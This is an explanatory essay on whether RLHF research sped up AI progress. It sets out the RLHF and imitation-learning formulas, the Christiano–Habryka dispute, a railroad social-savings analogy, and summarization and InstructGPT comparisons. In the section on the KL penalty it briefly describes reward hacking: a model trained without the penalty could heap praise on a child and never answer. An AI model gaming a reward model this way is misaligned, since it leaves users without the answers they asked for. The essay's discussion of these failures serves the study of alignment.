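# Did an alignment technique speed up AI capabilities? Judging what would have been used without it

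## The question and the training methods involved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare answers from a language model. The developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the modern form of the method from 2017 on. They meant it as an alignment technique, a method for making an AI system do what its developers or users intend. It also made language models more useful, and people in AI safety have argued ever since about whether it sped up AI progress, and by how much.

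In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to commercial progress. "Imitation learning works nearly as well", he wrote, meaning that developers could have got most of the benefit by training a model to reproduce good example answers. He also argued that others would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible. He thought it was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that example dialogues good enough to replace it would have been much harder to produce and control.

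Both accepted that RLHF improves a language model. They disagreed about the counterfactual (what would have happened without the work), specifically how much worse the closest substitute was and how soon someone else would have developed the same method.

Safety researchers care whether their work speeds up AI capabilities because if powerful AI systems arrive sooner, less of the research on controlling them will be ready. A method that makes today's systems more useful brings money and people into AI development, which may make powerful systems arrive sooner. This side effect of safety research is usually called a capabilities externality. Its size is called an acceleration, meaning how much earlier a given level of capability arrives because of the work. RLHF is an awkward case because an assistant that does what its user wants is both better aligned and a better product. *InstructGPT,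 and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note written soon after OpenAI published its RLHF-trained model InstructGPT, recommended the work to "purely capabilities focused folks" as well, because it got equal performance from a model about a hundred times smaller. Christiano thought people should expect a small effect by default, since safety researchers are few and do not aim at speed, but he allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

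### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, used one prompt to illustrate the problem, "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, continued with more requests of the same sort, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, each for a six-year-old. That is a reasonable prediction, since such a line on a web page might well be part of a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying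 that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. InstructGPT answered the same prompt by saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

GPT-3 could write about space travel when the preceding text called for it. Developers had several ways to get an answer out of it.

### Imitation learning

The most direct way is to show the model what an answer looks like. A contractor reads the moon-landing prompt and writes two or three sentences for a child. Other contractors do the same for thousands of other prompts. The developers then continue training the base model on these demonstrations, with the same kind of objective as before. For language models this is the same thing as supervised fine-tuning. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the demonstrated answer, $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of such pairs and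 $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. The loss, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the contractor's answer begins with "People" and the base model gives that word a probability of 10% after the prompt. The word adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds 0.7. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to respond to a request by answering it.

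About 40 contractors supplied the human data for InstructGPT, and the imitation stage used about 13,000 training prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). That is a small amount of text compared with what GPT-3 had already been trained on.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists several weaknesses of the loss. It does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so it can penalize writing "photos" where the contractor wrote "pictures" as heavily as sending the astronauts to Mars. It also pushes the model to match every demonstration, including careless ones. And during training the model always continues a person's text, while in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. How much these weaknesses matter in practice is an empirical question, and much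 of the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka depends on the answer.

### The reward model

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave this as a main reason for learning from comparisons, because it lets people teach a task they cannot demonstrate, as long as they can recognize when it is done well. Comparisons also have an advantage over fine-grained scores, which people struggled to give consistently, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

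So the developers let the model write several answers to the moon-landing prompt and ask a labeler which is best. Answer A might say that people flew to the moon in a rocket and walked about on it, and answer B might begin with orbital velocity. The labeler picks A. The developers then build a reward model, usually by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

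$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' actual choices probable. With $y_w$ for the answer that a labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the one passed over, the loss is

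$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 88%. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the labeler prefers A, but 2.13 if the labeler prefers B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

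Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each prompt by asking labelers to rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The scores from reward models trained on these rankings are a rough guide to what people want. In one test, such models predicted the choices of labelers whose data was not used to train them about 70% of the time, while the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

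### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The model now practices. It receives the moon-landing prompt and writes its own answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in OpenAI's language work, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human need read these answers. The objective to maximize is

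$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, usually one already trained by imitation learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from it. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that training has made a hundred times more likely loses $0.1\times\ln 100\approx 0.46$ points of reward.

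The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the starting model writes. Suppose labelers tended to prefer warm replies to the six-year-old. Without a penalty, training could produce a model that heaps praise on the child and never mentions the moon, because the reward model had no examples showing that such replies are bad. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the model drift further brought higher reward but less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model from settling on one stock answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original text-prediction training, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests, a loss they called an alignment tax.

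For a fixed reward model the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Ideal RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already have given, though real training only approximates this. OpenAI described InstructGPT in similar terms: the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, and it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. This does not settle whether RLHF sped anything up. A capability that customers cannot get at earns little money, and unlocking it may draw in as much investment as creating it would.

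### Cheaper ways to a similar end

RLHF is laborious because it requires labelers, a reward model and a reinforcement learning run that is hard to keep stable. Without it, developers would have used a simpler method.

The simplest method is prompting, which requires no training. A developer puts a few questions with child-friendly answers before the moon-landing request, which makes another child-friendly answer the most likely continuation. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 with such a prefix. Two of the researchers competed to find a good one, spending an hour each, and the winner was chosen by its reward-model score. Human ratings therefore influenced even the prompted GPT-3.

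A developer who has a reward model can skip reinforcement learning and choose the best of $n$ samples. The starting model writes, say, 16 explanations of the moon landing, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one. If one explanation in ten is good and the reward model reliably scores good ones highest, the user gets a good one with probability $1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%$. This method generates 16 times as much text for every request, for as long as the product runs, whereas RLHF does its extra computation during training.

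It is possible to work out how far this selection moves the output from the starting model, on the same scale as the RLHF penalty. Rank the starting model's answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, the KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

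With $n=16$, best-of-$n$ sampling gives a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the original model. To reach 10 nats, a developer would need some 60,000 samples per request, so the method is practical only for small divergences.

Developers can also train on highly rated samples. The model writes many answers, people or a reward model rate them, and the developers use the best ones for ordinary imitation learning. This method is closely related to RLHF. In the formulas of Jiang and colleagues, both imitation learning and reinforcement learning change the parameters in the direction that makes an answer more probable, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Imitation learning does this for answers that someone else wrote, all weighted equally, while reinforcement learning does it for the model's own answers, each weighted by its reward. If every sample above the cutoff gets a reward of 1 and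 every other sample gets 0, a single round of reinforcement learning is the same as imitation learning on the samples kept. The simpler method loses the finer grading of answers and does not actively train the model away from bad ones.

| Method | What people supply | Where the computing cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few worked examples | A longer input for every request |
| Imitation learning | Written answers | One short training run |
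| Best of $n$ samples | Ratings | $n$ answers for every request |
| Training on highly rated samples | Ratings | Sampling, then a short training run |
| RLHF | Ratings, and usually written answers to start from | Training a reward model, then repeated sampling and updating |

When a program can check the answer, as with a sum, its checks can replace the ratings. Jiang and colleagues describe training of this kind on self-generated samples. No program can check whether a six-year-old will follow an account of the moon landing, so for open-ended requests like this, only prompting and imitation learning avoid the need for ratings. A company that already has the ratings and a reward model has done much of the work of RLHF and would be unlikely to stop there for long. The dispute therefore centers on imitation learning. Even the imitation-trained model in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments depended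 slightly on the reward model, because they used its scores to decide which version to keep.

### RLHF at OpenAI, 2015 to 2022

Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. The essay *Efficient feedback* describes training a system to make decisions that a person would rate highly, rather than to imitate the person's own decisions. The main difficulty, according to the essay, is that the ratings tend to be specific to the system being trained, so developers cannot collect them once and reuse them for every later model. Christiano says most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on such expensive human evaluations was impractical.

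Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered a cautious first project with simulated feedback. His manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues then trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. The researchers cited earlier work on learning from preferences, some of which used the same basic approach on much simpler problems, and described their contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks.

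Researchers next tried RLHF on language. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype on LSTMs, the type of neural network then common for text, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team that year, but its first RLHF project was not complete until 2019. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style, for which 5,000 comparisons were enough, and to summarize articles and forum posts, using 60,000 comparisons. The summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking accuracy with a shortcut that rewarded copying. On summaries of forum posts, the researchers agreed with the labelers' choice among four options only 46% of the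 time.

Stiennon and colleagues fixed this in 2020. They used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, trained and supervised the labelers closely, and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs. This was higher than the earlier figure partly because labelers chose between two options instead of four. Researchers on both projects gave safety as a motive, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote of a long-term concern about AI systems whose aims diverge from what people want. Christiano thought the 2020 result was polished enough to use in a product. Part of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began working on that, and Christiano left at the start of 2021.

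Imitation learning reached OpenAI's products before RLHF did. In January 2021 OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT on its API, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the early versions had learned from demonstrations alone. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made newer InstructGPT models the API's default and called this the first application of its alignment research to its product. In a footnote, it added that the deployed models were trained on the same human feedback data but with a "slightly different training method" than the published one. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, an RLHF-trained assistant that anyone could use in a browser. Christiano published his defense of the research less than two months later.

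## Stating what is removed and what takes its place

In a footnote he later added to his defense of RLHF, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. In the discussion under the same post, he put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The two guesses are compatible because one is about removing a researcher's contribution and the other is about removing a product launch, and different things would have taken their place.

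"Did RLHF accelerate AI?" can mean at least four different questions. One can ask how events would have gone without the early work of OpenAI's team, without any use of the technique, without the release of ChatGPT, or without the safety-motivated people who helped to train large language models and found AI companies. These questions are easy to confuse. Christiano's footnote covers both his RLHF research and his part in early language-model training, so his estimate of a few days is not for the technique alone.

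### The early work and the technique itself

If OpenAI's researchers had worked on something other than RLHF from 2017 to 2020, Christiano was sure that others would have developed it later. Until then, companies would have relied on imitation learning and prompting. Developing RLHF later might even have been easier, since a more capable model can predict people's judgments with few or no new labels.

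The delay counts only from when someone had a use for RLHF. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about two years after the summarization work. If a rival group had started years late but caught up in time for that launch, the pace of AI progress would have been the same.

Christiano suggested that John Schulman could have done the work instead. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano believed his team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing obstacles to commercial products. Schulman therefore counts as a possible replacement if the counterfactual removes only the 2017–2020 project, but not if it removes every safety-motivated researcher.

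Removing RLHF permanently and for everyone is a more drastic change. The gap then lasts until some other method overtakes RLHF. We also have to specify what the ban covers. A ban that still permits training on highly rated samples may set developers back only slightly, while a ban on every use of human ratings leaves them with prompting and written demonstrations.

The reason nobody uses the technique also matters. Christiano thought that if the world never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. In that world, the absence of RLHF would make no difference, so the case can't be used to estimate its value. That requires imagining an arbitrary ban on RLHF that changes nothing else. An experimenter does roughly this by training two copies of the same model, one with RLHF and one without. The experiment measures the performance gap, but not how long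 developers would have gone without the method.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI could have trained the same model and offered it only to software developers through the API. In that case, paying customers would still have used a model trained with RLHF, but the general public would not have gotten a capable chatbot in November 2022.

Christiano attributed much of ChatGPT's impact to a mismatch between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. Few people had noticed the progress since GPT-3 until they could try it in a chat window open to anyone. He thought that without ChatGPT another product would have closed the mismatch before long, probably GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later. On this view, a later launch takes ChatGPT's place, and the actual launch moved money and attention forward by months. He proposed measuring the effect as "how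 many dollars of investment how far forward in time".

If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, as Habryka held, then ChatGPT would not have succeeded without it, and the technique is responsible for what followed. If a chatbot trained on good example dialogues instead would have done about as well, as Christiano thought, then the consequences of the launch, however large, are almost no evidence about RLHF's effect.

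Effects measured by removing one factor at a time can each be correct, but their sum is meaningless. Suppose the launch needed both a well-behaved model and a free web page. Removing either one would have prevented the launch, so each accounts for the whole effect, and the two shares add up to 200%. Christiano made a related complaint about Habryka's reasoning. OpenAI's existence, Google's early reluctance to scale up language models, the surprising success of the transformer (the type of neural network behind GPT-3) and Microsoft's willingness to invest could each be given some credit for the AI boom, and he thought that effects as large as the one Habryka gave ChatGPT would add up to far more than there was to explain.

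### The people who trained the models

Christiano did think there was a serious case that safety researchers had done harm, but he based it mainly on "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models, not the RLHF stuff". People who helped scale up the original training on text contributed directly to capabilities, whatever happened to the model afterwards.

At OpenAI, alignment and capabilities work were hard to separate. Irving's team had to build much of the infrastructure for training and running language models while colleagues were developing GPT-2. Dario Amodei later made a stronger claim in a recorded conversation with Anthropic's other co-founders, saying that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Another co-founder added, and Amodei agreed, that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei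 had started at OpenAI, partly because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously.

This account relies on participants' memories of their own motives, and "the whole reason" is a strong phrase, since the company also had commercial and scientific interests in the decision. Still, the participants had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of safety in speeding up AI. Their firsthand account is good evidence of who scaled the models and why, but much weaker evidence that nobody else would have done so. Researchers at Google had invented the transformer in 2017, and Google later trained very large language models of its own. If the safety team had stayed out, Google or other researchers at OpenAI would probably have done the scaling instead, after a delay that can't be estimated from the account.

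Amodei's explanation also raises the possibility that RLHF caused the scaling by giving the team a reason to want better models, but the team had other reasons too. Irving wanted to go on to debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Christiano wanted to break hard questions into parts that people could judge with AI help. Both plans needed capable language models, and Christiano later admitted that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. The wish to forecast AI trends did not depend on RLHF. If the same people had never thought of RLHF, they would probably have scaled up language models anyway, so most of the responsibility for that work lies with them and their broader plans rather than with the technique.

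Some people in the AI safety community apply the charge of speeding up capabilities to founding companies as well as training models. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the past decade's capabilities progress and that both have been closely intertwined with safety researchers, so helping to create such a company should count as capabilities work. If it does, the safety community did a significant fraction of all capabilities work, and any estimate that counts only published techniques is far too low.

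One reply is that adding one more safety researcher should now make much less difference to AI progress than it once did. Safety researchers were always a small share of the people advancing AI, but they were once a much larger share of the few who took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) seriously. That gave them unusual influence over the first companies that tried to build it. Now many machine learning researchers take AGI seriously, and funding comes from many sources. Defenders of programs that recruit people into AI safety similarly argue that these programs will affect the pace of AI less in the future than any effect they had in the past.

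Critics answer that people can now talk about AGI respectably without thinking hard about it. They argue that acceleration comes from people who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like and then build the next step. Their example is Anthropic. They say its staff took recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) more seriously than most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did, and that this helped the company catch up from far behind.

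The argument about changed conditions is plausible for a person deciding today whether to join the field. It doesn't reduce the effect the community as a whole may have had before 2022, because removing one newcomer in 2026 is a different change to history from removing every safety-motivated founder since 2015. Anyone who removes all those founders and counts the laboratories' existence against the safety movement also has to count in its favor the safety research and public warnings that came out of those laboratories.

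None of this applies easily to RLHF. OpenAI was founded in 2015, two years before its first RLHF paper, so RLHF cannot have been the reason for founding it. Someone could believe that the safety community sped up AI by years and that RLHF itself sped it up by days.

### A formula for keeping the quantities apart

The following formula does not come from the literature. It is only bookkeeping, but it shows which quantities an estimate needs:

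$$A \approx g\times d\times s + L.$$

$A$ is the acceleration in weeks. The performance gap $g$ is the proportion by which the technique makes AI systems more useful than the closest substitute would. The adoption delay $d$ is the number of weeks between when the technique came into use and when others would have developed and used it. The response $s$ is the percentage increase in the speed of progress divided by the percentage gain in usefulness, so if a 10% gain in usefulness makes progress 1% faster, $s=0.1$. Later spillovers $L$, also in weeks, cover what the technique leads to afterwards, such as its contribution to reasoning models.

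To derive the product, let progress without the technique run at a pace of 1, so that each week brings one week's worth of improvement. With the technique, it runs at $1+sg$. After $d$ weeks, the world with the technique has made $d(1+sg)$ weeks' worth of progress, which puts it $sgd$ weeks ahead. Once the others adopt the technique, both worlds run at the same pace and the lead stays the same. Christiano's guesses about his own work are related in the same way. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

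For an invented example, suppose RLHF makes an assistant 20% more useful than imitation learning does, others would have adopted it after 50 weeks, and $s=0.1$. Progress runs 2% faster for 50 weeks, so

$$A\approx 0.2\times 50\times 0.1 = 1\text{ week},$$

before any spillovers. Because the terms multiply, moderate disagreements about each of them produce a large one about the result. Someone who thinks the gap is 5% and the delay 26 weeks gets about one day. Someone who thinks the gap is 50% and the delay two years gets more than five weeks. They have not even disagreed about $s$, which is probably the hardest of the three to measure.

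The formula treats the gap as constant, but developers without RLHF would have put more effort into imitation learning, which would have narrowed it. If the gap shrank steadily to zero over the delay, the product would be half as large. The formula also assumes that usefulness increases smoothly, but a chatbot that embarrasses its company may be impossible to sell, however good its average answer is. $L$ can also be negative. Christiano expected that holding back RLHF would create an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then investing faster once they noticed, which would cancel most of the time gained.

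The terms also depend on what is removed. For the early work, $d$ lasts until another group catches up, and for the technique as a whole, it lasts until something better replaces RLHF. For the release of ChatGPT, $g$ is the difference in public attention and use between ChatGPT and existing products, and $d$ is the time until another product would have caught on. The formula does not apply to the people who scaled up language models, because they advanced capabilities directly, without first making an existing model more useful. Their contribution needs a separate estimate.

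### Railroads, canals and wagons

Economic historians have argued about a problem of the same form since the 1960s. Many of them had regarded the railroad as indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. Robert Fogel, then at the start of his career, tested the claim in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* by working out what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places without railroads. He called the extra cost the social saving. In the notation of Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a review of the method, it is

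$$\text{social saving}=(c_{t-1}-c_t)\,Q_t,$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the cost of a unit with the old technology, $c_t$ the cost with the new one, and $Q_t$ the quantity that people use after the change. If a million people get something for \$8 instead of \$10, the saving is \$2 million.

Fogel began by arguing that universal adoption doesn't prove great value. If railroads had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, they would have taken all the traffic while adding almost nothing to national income. Likewise, RLHF's spread through the industry shows that developers preferred it to the alternatives, but it doesn't show by how much.

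The result depended heavily on the substitute. Fogel found that railroads would have been worth more than a third of national income in 1890 if wagons were the only alternative. When he compared railroads with canals, the saving on long-distance shipments of farm products was about 1% of national income. A country without railroads would have used both wagons and canals, so he had to decide which goods would have gone by water. He studied detailed terrain maps and designed 37 additional canals, totaling about 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth building. Even without adjustments like these canals, he put the saving on all freight in 1890 at no more than 4.7% of gross national product (GNP).

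Most of the saving came from places where the alternative was worst. Leunig reports that about 85% of it came from replacing wagons. In a similar study of the years before the Civil War, Albert Fishlow attributed only 8% of the total to the busy trunk lines, which mostly ran where good canals already existed. An average gap between RLHF and imitation learning could be similarly misleading if the two do equally well on ordinary requests and RLHF is much better on the few where demonstrations work badly.

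The economic historian Lance Davis, looking back on Fogel's book, expressed its conclusion as a delay. He wrote that without railroads, the country would have reached its January 1, 1890 income per person by March 31 of that year. The question about RLHF concerns the same kind of acceleration. Converting a percentage into a length of time requires choosing a growth rate and deciding which effects to include. If income per person was growing by, say, 2% a year, three months of growth is 0.5%, close to the 0.6% of GNP that Davis reports for long-distance farm shipments alone. At that rate, Fogel's ceiling of 4.7% for all freight would correspond to more than two years.

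Some of the critics' doubts about the extra canals in Fogel's counterfactual mattered little. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, Fogel (1979) calculated that doubling the canals' construction cost would raise the saving on farm products only from 1.8% to 1.9% of GNP. A more serious objection was that he had held the rest of the economy fixed.

In one respect this made railroads look too valuable. If shipping had cost twice as much, people would have shipped less, and Fogel's formula charges them for the full amount anyway. Suppose the quantity shipped is $1/P$ at price $P$, so that a doubled price halves the traffic, and suppose railroads cut the price from 2 to 1. The social saving is $(2-1)\times 1=1$. The gain to shippers, in the usual economic measure, is the area under the demand curve between the two prices,

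$$\int_1^2\frac{dP}{P}=\ln 2\approx 0.69,$$

so the social saving overstates it by almost half.

Paul David argued in 1969 that another omission worked in the opposite direction and was far larger. Cheap transport lets factories sell to more distant customers, and if bigger factories have lower costs, the gain spreads to industries that Fogel never counted. David thought the true benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig accepts the point in principle but considers the number weak, because David named no such industry and estimated no effects. Leunig gives his own example, the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. Such a business needed fast, reliable long-distance delivery, which canals could not provide.

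It took decades for anyone to produce a well-supported estimate of this kind of effect. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) did so in *Growth Off the Rails*, using county records from the Census of Manufactures. Manufacturers spent only about 80% of their revenue, on average, on materials, labor and capital. This suggests that they were producing less than was efficient, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they kept prices high. Expansion would then add more to output than it cost, and better access to markets made manufacturers expand. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that productivity would have been 5.5% lower without railroads if the US population had stayed at its actual 1890 level, on top of a 2.7% loss from transport costs that they take from Fogel. If fewer immigrants had come because the country was poorer, the estimated loss rises to 27%.

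Without railroads, canals would also have developed differently. Fogel assumed that water transport would be competitive in a country without railroads, an assumption the economist Thomas Holmes criticizes in the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*. In *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, Swisher (2017) modeled companies that build canals only where they expect a profit. Without railroads, they build about six times as many links as they did in reality, but output in 1861 is still 45% lower because canals and railroads fed traffic to each other. Swisher regards this figure as an upper bound because he treats transport as the only source of growth. Imitation learning and RLHF are also partly complements, since RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on demonstrations.

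| Estimate | What replaces railroads | What can change in response | Loss without railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, 1890 | Wagons only | Nothing | Over a third of national income |
| Fogel, 1890 | Waterways and wagons | Nothing | At most 4.7% of GNP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 1890 | Waterways and wagons | Where and how much people produce | 8.2% of productivity |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 1890 | Waterways and wagons | Production and total population | 27% of productivity |
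| Swisher, 1861 | Canals that companies choose to build | Production and the canal network | 45% of output |

A weak substitute does not by itself make the estimated economic loss large. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) found that removing the railroads would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that more canals would have made up only 13% of that loss. But in the version published in 2016, they calculated that the fall in land value amounted to a 3.2% loss for the whole economy, close to Fogel's figure. Their estimate rose to 8% and then 27% only when they allowed manufacturing and population to respond.

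A side-by-side test of an RLHF model and an imitation-trained one measures $g$ and is analogous to comparing freight rates. Investors who fund AI because assistants have become useful, and companies that enter the market to compete, are like the factories and immigrants in the railroad case, and their reactions belong in $s$ and $L$. The acceleration could therefore be large even if the performance gap is small. But Fogel and his critics imagined an America in which nobody ever built a railroad. The early RLHF researchers at most brought forward something that others would have built later, so even a loss of 27% would have lasted only until the others caught up.

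## Testing how close imitation learning comes to RLHF

In an ideal test of the performance gap, two teams with equal budgets would start from the same base model. One team would use RLHF, the other only imitation learning, and customers would decide which assistant was worth more. Nobody has published that experiment. Researchers have run others that share parts of its design, usually to show that a new method works. The gap they found depends on the task, the judges and the quality of the answers the model imitated.

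Some researchers expected imitation learning to fall well short of RLHF before anyone had measured the gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues, points out that even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source. Leike's team concluded that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term, though it might serve as a stepping stone. This argument is weaker for the assistants of 2022, which still wrote worse than a competent contractor on many tasks. A developer could improve them a good deal by imitation before they matched the contractors.

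### Summaries of Reddit posts

The 2020 summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues was the first of these tests on a large language model to produce a clear result. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and trained models to reproduce those summaries. They then trained some of the models further with RLHF. To score a model, labelers compared its summary with the original poster's and chose the better one.

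Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. As Leike's argument predicts, the imitation-trained model fell somewhat short of the posters' summaries and the RLHF model surpassed them. The results also suggest that a developer limited to imitation could have run a model ten times larger, using very roughly ten times as much computation per summary, and still have had worse summaries.

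Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, which labelers liked. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the RLHF model's summaries at this size to the posters' about 65% of the time.

The imitation-trained models also learned from mediocre examples. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to only 23% of the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, compared with 20% of those by the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model and 45% of those by the RLHF model of the same size. Stiennon and colleagues had bought thousands of hours of labelers' time for comparisons. They wrote that spending a similar amount of time on good demonstrations would have been prohibitively expensive, so they did not test this. Their experiment therefore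 compares RLHF with imitation of the summaries Reddit users wrote.

The same project provides some evidence of how well imitation learning works with more suitable demonstrations. Its Reddit-trained models summarized news articles, and labelers rated the summaries on the same seven-point scale. The imitation-trained model averaged 4.41 and the RLHF model 5.25. A third model, trained by imitation on summaries of news articles, averaged 5.40. Imitation learning on the right task therefore did about as well as RLHF on a related one. Length complicates this comparison too, because the news-trained model wrote nearly twice as much. The first three sentences of each article, copied unchanged, averaged 6.23, higher than any model's score.

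Reinforcement learning may have contributed little to the quality of the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also used the same reward model to choose the best of $n$ samples. Labelers found the chosen samples about as good as the RLHF model's summaries with the same average reward. Most of the gain apparently came from the ratings, so developers would have lost little from a ban on reinforcement learning alone.

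### Requests from OpenAI's customers

Summarization is a narrow task, and the 2022 InstructGPT experiments by Ouyang and colleagues are more relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT. Their test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose data was not used in training. About 46% of customers' prompts asked for original text, 11% for brainstorming and 8% for chat. All the models started from GPT-3, so labelers could compare RLHF with imitation at the same size. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred the RLHF model to the imitation model 73.4% of the time, plus or minus two points. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

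| Alternative to InstructGPT (all 175 billion parameters) | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 as it was | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a public collection of language tasks | 79% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a similar collection | 78% ± 4 |
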